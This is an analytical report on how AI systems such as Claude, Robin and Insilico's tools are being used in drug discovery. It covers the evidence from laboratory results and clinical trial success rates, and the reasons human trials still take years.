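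By May 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, had used a system of AI agents called Robin to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It listed existing drugs that might do this, and human researchers tested them on cells in the laboratory. Robin analysed the results and suggested a second round of tests, which led to ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan. Cells treated with ripasudil cleared more debris, but no one has yet shown that this would save patients' sight.

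On a small scale, Robin did what Amodei hopes for by proposing an idea and learning from the experiment. But the conditions were favourable, because the cells responded within days and doctors already knew a good deal about the safety of ripasudil, an existing drug.

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up depends heavily on new techniques such as CRISPR. The "Claude-led discovery" he announced in September 2026 might lead to another such technique. The discovery concerns reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and which bacteria often use to defend themselves against viruses.

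Anthropic's scientists asked Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems containing these enzymes. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), AI agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions, with one agent carrying out each task and another reviewing it. They collected about 200,000 groups of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them and wrote 19 reports for people to read. One agent found the new system during a side investigation, when it read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noticed a long series of evenly spaced repeats. It compared the repeats with known systems and searched the literature before reporting them.

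The DNA belongs to viruses that infect bacteria, and the repeats resemble the part of CRISPR that stores its guide sequences. In laboratory tests, Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8 percent of the viral RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that the virus uses them. The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. There is hope of a gene-editing tool because the few known systems with the same features can all cut, copy or paste DNA.

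This stage corresponds to 1987 in the history of CRISPR, when researchers had found the repeats but could not explain them. Biologists now have far better tools, however, and know what such a pattern may mean. Other recent discoveries were further along when announced. In February 2025, the McGovern Institute (2025) at MIT reported on TIGR, a family of systems that researchers also found by searching natural diversity. They had already shown that they could reprogram TIGR to target any DNA sequence.

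How much of the discovery belongs to Claude is also in dispute. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) calls it a major advance because the AI worked mostly on its own. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively while completing his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his own research describes essentially the same finding. He had kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work, but thinks the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. His research is unpublished, so outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings.

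Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thinks such systems do "grunt work" very well when specialists direct them, and he pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up four of the paper's six authors. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London gave the agents more credit for judging which parts of the data mattered. He added that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and gaining useful knowledge from it. If so, the 21.5 hours covered the easiest part of the discovery to speed up.

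### Designing a molecule

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein and blocking or activating it. Once scientists have a target protein and know its shape, they can try to design a molecule that attaches to it. Protein engineers have specialised AI programs that propose new proteins and predict how well they will fit, but experts have needed days or weeks per target to run these programs well.

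In August 2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude could do that expert's job. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes the task of designing minibinders, small proteins that hold tightly to a chosen target. The company gave Claude detailed written instructions, research papers and access to public protein-design programs. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should attach, ran the programs, improved the designs over several rounds and selected 30 per target. Staff approved requests for access and kept the computers running, but gave no further scientific advice. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested whether they bound.

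| Set-up | Time allowed | Limit on computing | Designs that bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, all targets together | 48 hours | 12,500 chip-hours | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets together | 48 hours | 12,500 chip-hours | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours per target | 2,500 chip-hours per target | 35.1% |
| Typical design campaign | | | 10–15% |

In total, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. For at least six targets, some designs bound tightly enough to meet Anthropic's standard for high affinity. For at least four, Claude's designs matched or beat the strongest binding previously reported. One target, RBX1, had been the subject of an Adaptyv competition in which 3.7 percent of the entries bound. By comparison, 40 percent of Mythos Preview's designs for RBX1 bound, and the design it ranked first bound more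 strongly than the winning entry.

The success rate varied from 0 to 90 percent between targets. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein worked, because its smooth, flexible surface gives binders little to hold. Mythos Preview failed to design binders for TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation, but the weaker model, Opus 4.8, succeeded. Anthropic doesn't know why. The company began with 16 targets but left one out because the laboratory results were inconclusive.

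As The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out, the headline numbers are Anthropic's own, although outsiders did the laboratory work. The comparison with a typical campaign is rough, because Anthropic took the 10 to 15 percent from a public collection of designs by many groups, which worked on different targets and with different amounts of computing power. Most of Anthropic's own targets are standard in the field and thoroughly studied, so a poorly understood protein would probably be harder. Anthropic required original designs and included targets from recent competitions to limit copying.

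The time Claude took may be the most important result for research speed. Suppose an expert needs four weeks to design a set of binders and a laboratory needs three weeks to make and test them. If Claude does the design in two days, the cycle shrinks from seven weeks to a little over three, and research goes about twice as fast. A better success rate makes each cycle more productive but doesn't shorten it, because the laboratory tests all 30 designs at once.

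Other groups have made similar progress. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, developed a system called Germinal that designs antibodies, which, unlike minibinders, are an established type of medicine. In *Arc Discoveries*, the institute's co-founder Patrick Collison reports success rates of up to 22 percent, so a laboratory might test a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. In the same week in 2025, Arc scientists announced that they had used an AI model called Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built the viruses, which killed *E. coli*. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that the team of Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR gene editing, used AI to design an enzyme that does not exist in nature and can bind to and cut DNA.

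The virus and the enzyme passed a harder test than the minibinders did, because they had to do something as well as attach.

### What binding does not show

A design that binds to its target protein in a laboratory test may have attached to a part that doesn't affect how the protein works. Binding also doesn't show that the design has the other properties of a drug candidate, that the immune system will tolerate it, or that a manufacturer could produce it in quantity. Anthropic calls a high-affinity binder "just the first step" towards a drug-like molecule.

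Even a perfect binder won't help patients if it binds the wrong target. Doctors know that TNFα is a good target because Humira and similar drugs relieve arthritis and other inflammatory diseases by blocking it. A new TNFα binder might lead to a better version of a treatment that already works. If the target is untested, researchers usually don't learn whether blocking it helps patients until Phase II trials, however good the binder is.

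Faster design could still help indirectly by improving the choice of targets before anyone begins a trial. A laboratory that can make a binder in days rather than months can study many proteins instead of only a few, using each binder to find out what blocking its protein does to cells.

### Testing in cells and animals

Zubair Jandali, who leads Anthropic's sales to health and life-science companies, described research at the June event as a loop of experiment, analysis and next question. He said the loop stalls at the computer, where scientists analyse the data. Anthropic's own examples support this claim for some kinds of work and contradict it for others.

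An example from chemistry supports the prediction. After making a substance, chemists must confirm what it is and how pure it is. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one sample, and the model returned the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It measured the purity at 96.4 percent, while the laboratory that had made the measurements got 96.33 percent. It also proposed a follow-up test that the laboratory had run independently. Claude first reported wrongly that all four peaks it was tracking in that test had disappeared, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

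Each instrument run took only a few minutes, and one of the two kinds of file needed about two minutes of hands-on processing, according to the laboratory's records. But the report arrived four days after the first measurement because the staff had other work to do. Most of the time that could be saved was waiting time, which AI can reduce by being available whenever a result comes in. However, this was a single routine sample, so it doesn't show how often Claude would make mistakes over thousands of samples.

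In the binder study, Claude finished its designs in a day or two, but the physical tests took weeks. Robots can reduce some of that delay. BigHat Biosciences, a California company that improves antibodies, combines AI with an automated laboratory. 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that a team there tested about 1,010 variants in about ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers re-examined the raw data and changed both the measurements and the experimental plan. The best variant bound more than ten times as strongly as the original, and another clumped together more than a hundred times more slowly.

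Such work suits machines because the samples are similar liquids that all go through the same steps. Robots are much less useful for handling living animals, so AI still has to work through people there. The limits that Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit described also matter most in work with animals.

Mithril Medicine is the clearest example of AI directing people. The company, which Anthropic bought in July 2026, had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. He was working on two rare genetic diseases that destroy children's muscles by weakening the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. His approach uses an antibody that binds to both and connects them. Eleven outside laboratories ran the experiments, while Claude helped with planning, data, contracts and schedules. Tranbarger went from the idea for one of the treatments to first results in mice in under 18 months.

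In that experiment, mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) adds that four of the eight untreated mice died during the study, compared with one in the highest-dose group. The results are encouraging, but the difference in deaths is weak evidence. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the treatment's favour about one time in seven. Many treatments that help mice later fail in people, and a bigger or faster mouse experiment wouldn't remove that problem.

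### The shortage of data

Fidji Simo, an adviser to OpenAI and formerly its president of applications, responded to Amodei's August post by objecting that a few days of AI analysis can't replace measurements that nobody has taken. She agreed with him that the industry must deliver real medical breakthroughs, and she thinks AI could eventually cure all diseases. But she argued that smarter models will not be enough. In Benzinga's *ChronicleBio Cofounder Fidji Simo Says AI Could Transform Disease Treatment*, she says that a lack of the right biological data is a bigger bottleneck than regulation in many areas.

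Simo expects AI to make particularly good progress on cancer, because decades of investment have produced large collections of gene sequences, tissue samples, scans and patient outcomes. She says much of this data does not exist for complex chronic diseases. She has a commercial interest in this argument, because she co-founded ChronicleBio, a company that is trying to collect the missing data. Amodei has a similar interest in the claim that intelligence is what medicine lacks.

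Amodei answers Simo's objection with the virtual biologist, which would decide what data to collect and help collect it. The research so far gives this some support. If Claude can choose genes better than a team with a spreadsheet, each $20,000 experiment will reveal more. At BigHat, Claude helped change the measurements while the project was still running. Mithril used it to coordinate experiments that would otherwise have needed more staff. Data is scarce partly because too few people have the time and skill to plan experiments, and AI can ease that shortage.

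This works best when an experiment takes days or weeks. To learn how a chronic disease begins, scientists may need to measure the same people for many years before they fall ill. AI could help them avoid spending a decade on the wrong measurements, but they would still have to wait for the results. Existing collections can reduce some of this waiting. UK Biobank, for example, holds samples from half a million volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, and scientists can still measure new things in their blood. But they can't study brain tissue or spinal fluid that nobody collected. Simo's objection is therefore strongest for slow diseases of organs that doctors can't easily sample, and weakest for questions that scientists can answer with cells in a dish.

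### Anthropic's biology programme

Anthropic is trying to address several of these limits. In February 2026 it announced partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, two large American research organisations. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) says that the partnerships use AI agents to analyse and label data and to coordinate research, tasks that can make projects take years. In *Partnering with Anthropic to supercharge research and help cure disease* (2026), the Allen Institute promises to cut such work "from months to hours". Biomni's results make that plausible for analysis, but the promise doesn't extend to whole experiments.

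In April, Anthropic paid about $400 million in stock for Coefficient Bio, an eight-person start-up that was building AI tools to choose targets, design molecules and plan trials. That spring it also formed the research group that later reported the viral repeats, and built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), a republished Reuters article, quotes Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, as saying that laboratory work would remain the final test in biology for some time. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것* (박, 2026) quotes a company representative who described its purpose as exploring how AI can support basic biology.

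Anthropic announced its own drug discovery programme on 30 June, aimed at diseases that drug companies neglect because treatments would earn too little. Buntz was sceptical, arguing that Anthropic wanted to look like a drug developer to the companies that buy its software. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published on 27 October, describes the programme's first projects, the two from Mithril, and its work with six outside organisations.

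Most of the six use Claude in the laboratory stage. Divergence Labs, which is working on food allergies, produced about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. It wants an antibody that pulls IgE, the molecule that triggers allergic reactions, off immune cells. Early screening found 20 designs that did, and three outperformed the standard drug. At Generate Biomedicines, six scientists used Claude to redesign a genetic instruction for immune cells that attack tumours. One version was about 70 percent shorter than the usual one, and cells that carried it made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise a tumour. The investment firm The Column Group is testing a tool for judging whether a target is worth pursuing, and has applied it to 45 pairs of targets and diseases.

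Some of the largest time savings were in paperwork. Chemists at Enveda, a company that looks for medicines in nature, had been spending up to 75 percent of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages of manufacturing records, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. The time people spent on the review fell from more than 25 hours to under three. This frees skilled people for other work, but it shortens a drug's development only when the document is holding it up.

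Anthropic expects the first of its own candidates to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028, if the results remain good. Going from idea to first volunteer would then take between three and a half and four years. The same work takes five and a half years in Paul's industry model, even with the target already chosen. At the average speed of trials and review, the drug would reach patients in 2039, more than two years after the end of the decade in Amodei's investor video. However, trials for rare diseases can be smaller and quicker than most.

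## How AI-discovered drugs have done in human trials

As of 18 November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the FDA is reviewing. More than a hundred others have entered human trials. So far they have passed Phase I more often than ordinary drugs do, and Phase II about as often.

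### What counts as AI-discovered

The term "AI-discovered" has no official definition. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, points out that neither FDA approval records nor the American registry of trials shows whether AI helped to discover a drug. Anyone counting these drugs has to set their own criteria and rely largely on what companies say about themselves.

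AI can help pick a drug's target, design the molecule, find a new use for an existing drug or suggest which patients to treat. The data company IQVIA checked how AI was involved in a set of drug programmes at small firms. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that in the largest group of programmes, AI designed a molecule, usually for a target that scientists already knew. Only a handful of programmes used AI both to pick the target and to design the molecule.

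Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-discovered drug depends on the definition. To find it, the American company Nimbus Therapeutics assessed more than 13,000 compounds using machine learning and physics simulation, which calculates the forces between atoms instead of learning from examples. The drug's target, an enzyme called TYK2, was already known. The FDA approved another TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, in 2022, according to BioPharma Dive. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, prefers not to call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug" because the company found the compound in 2020, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

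Counts of AI-discovered drugs in human trials vary. Haque and Sai-Palm, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a study for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, counted 117 drugs from 63 companies. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II, whether or not they succeeded. IntuitionLabs cites another tracker that lists more than 173 programmes in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023. That growth figure is unreliable, because a separate count found 67 such drugs already in trials in 2023.

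### Success rates by phase

People usually quote a separate count that Jayatunga and colleagues published in 2024. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* describes how they searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI companies and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Their broad definition included vaccines, existing drugs with new uses and ordinary compounds aimed at targets that AI had found. Only 24 of the compounds had Phase I results, and only 10 had Phase II results.

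| Group | Passed Phase I | Passed Phase II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All drugs, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% |
| AI-discovered, Jayatunga and colleagues | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| AI programmes at small firms, latest three years, IQVIA | 75% | About the same as similar firms without AI |

The Phase I result is probably not luck. If these drugs had the industry's usual 52 percent chance of passing, a group of 24 would do this well about once in 3,500 tries. But the result may have causes other than better design. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, and companies are more eager to announce successes than failures.

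The Phase II result is far weaker evidence. If each drug had the ordinary 29 percent chance of passing, at least four out of ten would still pass about a third of the time. The true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 12 to 74 percent. Commentators also disagree about whether 40 percent is good. ProMarket calls it the industry's ordinary rate, while the research firm PitchBook, in BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, considers it an improvement on a current average of 29 percent.

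IQVIA's newer figures are a useful check because the company verified that each programme used AI and compared the programmes with those at similar firms. Its sample is also small, and too few of the drugs have finished Phase III to give a success rate. Roland points out that if AI were only getting weak drugs through Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, and they don't.

An advantage in Phase I alone would raise the number of approvals. If AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I at IQVIA's rate of 75 percent and later stages at the industry's average rates, 11 of every 100 drugs entering trials would be approved, compared with 8 at the industry's average rates throughout. With Jayatunga's Phase I rate, the number would be 13. If the 40 percent success rate in Phase II also held up, it would be 18.

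### Why the advantage may stop at Phase I

Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including how well the body absorbs it and how long it stays in the blood. Chemists have measured such properties for decades, so AI has plenty of data to learn from. The choice of target matters more in Phase II. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the two rates that AI has become good at designing molecules with suitable properties but does not yet make the biological idea behind a drug any more likely to work.

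Bender and colleagues argue in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* that part of the advantage in Phase I may come from choosing easier projects. They note that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and familiar kinds of chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. IQVIA's comparison only partly addresses this, because it matched companies by type and size but not by how risky their targets were.

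### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of what AI can do in drug discovery, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs for no known reason. PharmaVoice reports that patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, even with existing drugs.

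Insilico's software picked the enzyme TNIK, which a lead investigator says nobody had linked to fibrosis before. A second AI system then generated molecules to block it. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's scientists say they went from discovering the target to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months. In Paul's industry model, the same work takes four and a half years even when the target is already known.

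After a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers, 71 patients in China joined a Phase IIa trial, a small first test in people with the disease. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how researchers randomly assigned the patients to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines. The trial's main purpose was to check safety.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo. In older trials, untreated patients lost around 200 millilitres in a year. Serious side effects from treatment were uncommon. The most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver damage and diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development.

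The improvement is striking because the disease normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual readings could have shifted the averages, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. The Phase III trial, which began treating patients in September 2026, should show whether the improvement is real. It will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 people at 47 Chinese centres. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

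If they are good, approval in China could follow in 2030. Human trials of rentosertib began around the start of 2022, so it would have spent about eight years in trials and review. That is somewhat faster than the industry average of ten and a half years, but far longer than the 18 months AI took to produce the candidate.

### Zasocitinib and other drugs for known targets

The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger. The Japanese drug company Takeda bought it from Nimbus after a successful Phase II trial and tested it in two large Phase III trials against a placebo and apremilast, an older pill. After 16 weeks, 69 to 71 percent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Dermatology Times' *Late-Breaking Data* (2026) reports that zasocitinib also beat apremilast.

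A later trial compared zasocitinib directly with Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), an existing drug that acts on the same enzyme. *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (Stein Gold, 2026) reports that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin by week 16, compared with 13.9 percent on Sotyktu. Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, thinks the new drug works better because it is more selective for TYK2 and keeps an inflammatory signal blocked for longer. Both are properties of the molecule, which Nimbus used its computers to improve.

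The FDA is giving the application priority review, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date. If approved then, the drug will have taken about seven years to go from compound to approval. Psoriasis trials can be fast because doctors can see within weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

Drug developers may also save time by skipping a trial phase, as Generate Biomedicines did with GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. The company used AI to make the antibody bind very tightly to its target and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. After a Phase I trial in 96 patients, the company went straight to two Phase III trials with a planned total of 1,572 people. It could skip a separate Phase II trial partly because an approved drug, Tezspire, already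 treats asthma by blocking the same target. Phase II trials take 3.6 years on average, so skipping one may save more time than faster design did. The main Phase III results are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

Both cases are good evidence that computers can help improve on a known treatment, but they offer little guidance for a disease like Alzheimer's, where the difficulty is knowing what a drug should target.

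### Recursion and Isomorphic Labs

The American company Recursion Pharmaceuticals has become one of the largest in AI drug discovery, partly by buying its British rival Exscientia in 2024. Its record is mixed. Its drug REC-994 was meant to treat cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain. In a Phase II trial, these lesions shrank in 50 percent of patients on the high dose and 28 percent of those on placebo. Recursion still abandoned REC-994 in May 2025, after results that PharmaVoice calls disappointing, and dropped two other drugs at the same time.

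The company has had better results with REC-4881, a drug for an inherited condition that fills the bowel with precancerous polyps. Takeda made the drug, and Recursion licensed it after AI suggested that its mechanism might work against this disease. In an early trial, the typical patient's polyp burden fell by 43 percent after 13 weeks and 53 percent after 25. Most patients still had fewer polyps than before treatment 12 weeks after stopping the drug. However, everyone in the trial knows they are getting the drug, and the trial won't finish until 2027.

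Isomorphic Labs had not named a drug candidate or treated a patient by the end of July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, set up the company in 2021 to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines. Isomorphic raised $600 million in 2025 and another $2.1 billion in May 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs it, first said its drugs would be in human trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026.

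### Drugs that failed

| Drug and developer | Disease | Trial | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase I | Seemed safe, but the developers dropped it in 2022 |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Phase IIa, 91 adults, 28 days | Safe, but didn't relieve itching or inflammation |
| VRG50635, Verge Genomics | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Phase Ib | Missed its main goal; a marker of nerve damage rose |
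| SGR-2921, Schrödinger | Blood cancer | Phase I | Stopped in 2025 after two deaths linked to treatment |

DSP-1181, which entered human trials in January 2020, is usually called the first AI-designed drug to do so. Its makers had finished the exploratory research in less than 12 months, far less time than usual. The drug was later dropped, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* uses it to show that a fast start doesn't guarantee progress, though companies also drop drugs for business reasons.

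The failures at BenevolentAI and Verge bear more directly on Amodei's argument. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 was safe but ineffective, the pattern the overall success rates suggest. Verge had used AI to find a new approach to ALS, and its researchers hoped to see less of a protein released into the blood by damaged nerves, but they saw more. SGR-2921, from a company that relies mainly on physics simulation, shows that the advantage in Phase I is only an average.

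### Two readings of the missing approval

Sceptics can point out that roughly $60 billion of investment since 2019 has not produced an approved drug, and that AI has not yet made development faster across the industry. According to Roland, average development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade, and overall success rates hadn't changed from the year before. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between one trial and the next had grown by three months.

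Defenders reply that it is too early to tell. At the industry's average speed, a drug that entered trials in January 2020 would reach the market in mid-2030. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) cites experts who blame the companies' troubles more on the economy and regulation than on the technology. The companies also used older tools to find their drugs. Nimbus identified zasocitinib in 2020, before DeepMind released its predicted structures for human proteins in July 2021.

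The defenders are right on the narrow question of approvals. Only eight of the 117 drugs that Haque and Sai-Palm counted had finished Phase II. At ordinary success rates, about two of those eight would reach Phase III and about one would eventually win approval, after another four or five years. The lack of approvals in 2026 is therefore to be expected whether AI made no difference or made drugs moderately better.

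The sceptics' better evidence comes from Phase II trials, where results so far show no clear gain. The defenders can't use their argument indefinitely, because trial results will always reflect the AI of several years earlier, and they could always say that the newest models would have done better. Insilico Medicine accepted a stricter standard in *AI Meets IPF*, which says that the company's average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate won't matter if the drugs don't succeed in trials.

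### The drugs of 2026 and Amodei's dates

Amodei's prediction concerns powerful AI, so these results can't refute it. The systems behind these drugs did one or two tasks each, whereas his virtual biologist would also plan experiments, question the results and invent new measurements. AI has repeatedly saved years in the laboratory, but to cure diseases that medicine doesn't understand, it must also choose better targets. That part of his argument still lacks support, because the evidence so far consists mainly of one promising trial in 71 people and a few failures.

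Companies around the world launched 79 new medicines in 2025. The IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year over the following five years, based on the late-stage pipeline and past success rates. Better success rates could raise that somewhat, but a tenfold rise before 2031 would need hundreds of extra drugs a year that aren't in late-stage trials today.

Drugs designed with the AI of 2026 will take longer to judge. If a company started looking for a new target in December 2026, chose a candidate as quickly as Insilico did and spent the usual year on safety tests, human trials would begin in mid-2029. If Phases I and II then took their average time, the company would learn in about May 2035 whether the target was a good one. Phase III and review now take more than four and a half years, but the company would have 18 months left before the deadline in Amodei's investor video.

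## Why human trials take years

In the February 2026 interview, Patel remarked that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei answered that he had made the same point in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then supposed, for the sake of argument, that they might take a year. Teslo attributes that figure to Amodei in her critique of the exchange, but in the published transcript Patel says it. Amodei's essay does also allow a year for developing a very effective drug.

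In the essay, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a very large trial to be sure it does more good than harm. If AI designed drugs with large, obvious effects, smaller trials would be enough and regulators could decide more easily.

### Success and speed

Teslo replies that this confuses the chance that a drug candidate turns out to be safe and effective with the time it takes to run the trial. That time depends on how quickly hospitals find patients, how quickly regulators respond and how long the body takes to show a result. A better candidate is more likely to succeed, but most of the waiting is the same for good and bad drugs.

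Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024) puts the chance of success for drugs entering Phase I between 2014 and 2023 at 6.7 percent, down from 7.9 percent in the count three years earlier.

Fewer failures could bring some cures sooner, even if no single trial ran faster. Phases I and II together take about six years on average. If finding a cure takes three attempts, each building on the failure of the last, the first two take about twelve years. Choosing the right drug at the first attempt would save those years, though that drug would still have to go through its own trials.

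### Where the time goes

Before an American company can give a new drug to people, it must apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to object, and an ethics board must approve the plan. The company then has to choose hospitals, agree on contracts with them and train their staff. In a survey reported in CenterWatch's *Tufts CSDD* (2018), this took an average of 31.4 weeks for Phase II and III trials, a month longer than ten years before. Much of the work was negotiating contracts and budgets.

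Ken Getz, who heads the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, gave more recent averages at a meeting of the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a partnership founded by the FDA and Duke University. The table shows his figures for Phase II and III trials, converted to months from CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025). Each row is a separate average, so the parts don't add up exactly.

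| Part of the trial | Other diseases | Cancer | Rare diseases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start-up, from final plan to first patient | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| First patient's first visit to last patient's last visit | 28 | 44 | 35 |
| Close-out, until the data are final | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Whole trial | 36 | 53 | 43 |

The long middle part includes recruitment, treatment and follow-up. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) cites IQVIA's figures for recruitment alone, which took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024. Together with Getz's 28 months for the whole middle part, this suggests that recruitment takes more than half the time and that treating and following the last patients takes about another year. This split is rough because the two sources count different trials.

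According to the IQVIA Institute, average recruitment time rose even though cancer trials recruited faster than before, because cancer trials made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting. IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) also attributes the longer average mainly to the number of cancer trials.

Trials have also become harder to run. Getz reported that the average large Phase III trial involved 301 medical procedures in 2025, up from 187 in 2015, and collected nearly three times as much data. It used 106 sites in 13 countries to enrol 737 patients, or about seven per site, down from about nine in 2015. In 2018–2021, 82 percent of Phase III trials had to make at least one substantial change to the plan, up from 66 percent a few years earlier.

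Many volunteers don't qualify. In trials for diseases of the brain and nerves, only 16 percent of the people screened in 2023 enrolled, down from 25 percent in 2019. At that rate, researchers have to screen about 4,600 people for a trial that needs 737 patients.

Time also passes between trials, while a company studies the results, decides whether to continue and prepares the next phase. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) lists these gaps as one of three main causes of delay, along with recruitment and the length of the trials. The median time for all human testing reached 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before.

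### What AI has shortened so far

AI has made the most measurable progress in finding patients for trials. *Translating evidence into practice* notes that only about 7 percent of adults with cancer enrol in treatment studies. Staff usually read medical records one at a time to find candidates, because details such as symptoms are often in doctors' free-text notes, which an ordinary database search misses.

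Language models can read those notes. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes a test of a system called RECTIFIER on records for a heart failure trial. Its accuracy on 13 entry requirements ranged from 97.9 to 100 percent, compared with 91.7 to 100 percent for trained staff. The largest gap was in deciding whether a patient had symptoms of heart failure. Another system, TrialGPT, judged individual requirements with 87.3 percent accuracy and cut screening time by 42.6 percent in a user study. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* reports this result but adds that no one has yet shown the same time saving in everyday work at trial sites.

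The 42.6 percent cut in screening time saves staff time on each record, but it may not shorten recruitment by as much, because the hospital still needs enough suitable patients who agree to take part. AI may make more patients eligible by showing which entry requirements are unnecessary. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes Trial Pathfinder, a program that uses real patients' records to estimate how a trial's results would change under looser requirements. In these simulations, researchers could relax some requirements without making the trial less safe or its results less reliable.

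*Doctors push back on Amodei's claim AI will end cancer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders told investors in a letter that the company's work can cut the time to write trial reports "from months to minutes". Anthropic was describing its own product while selling shares. Even if the claim is true of every report, cutting three months of writing after each of the three phases would take only nine months off a ten-year path, and less where the drug company was already preparing the next trial while it wrote.

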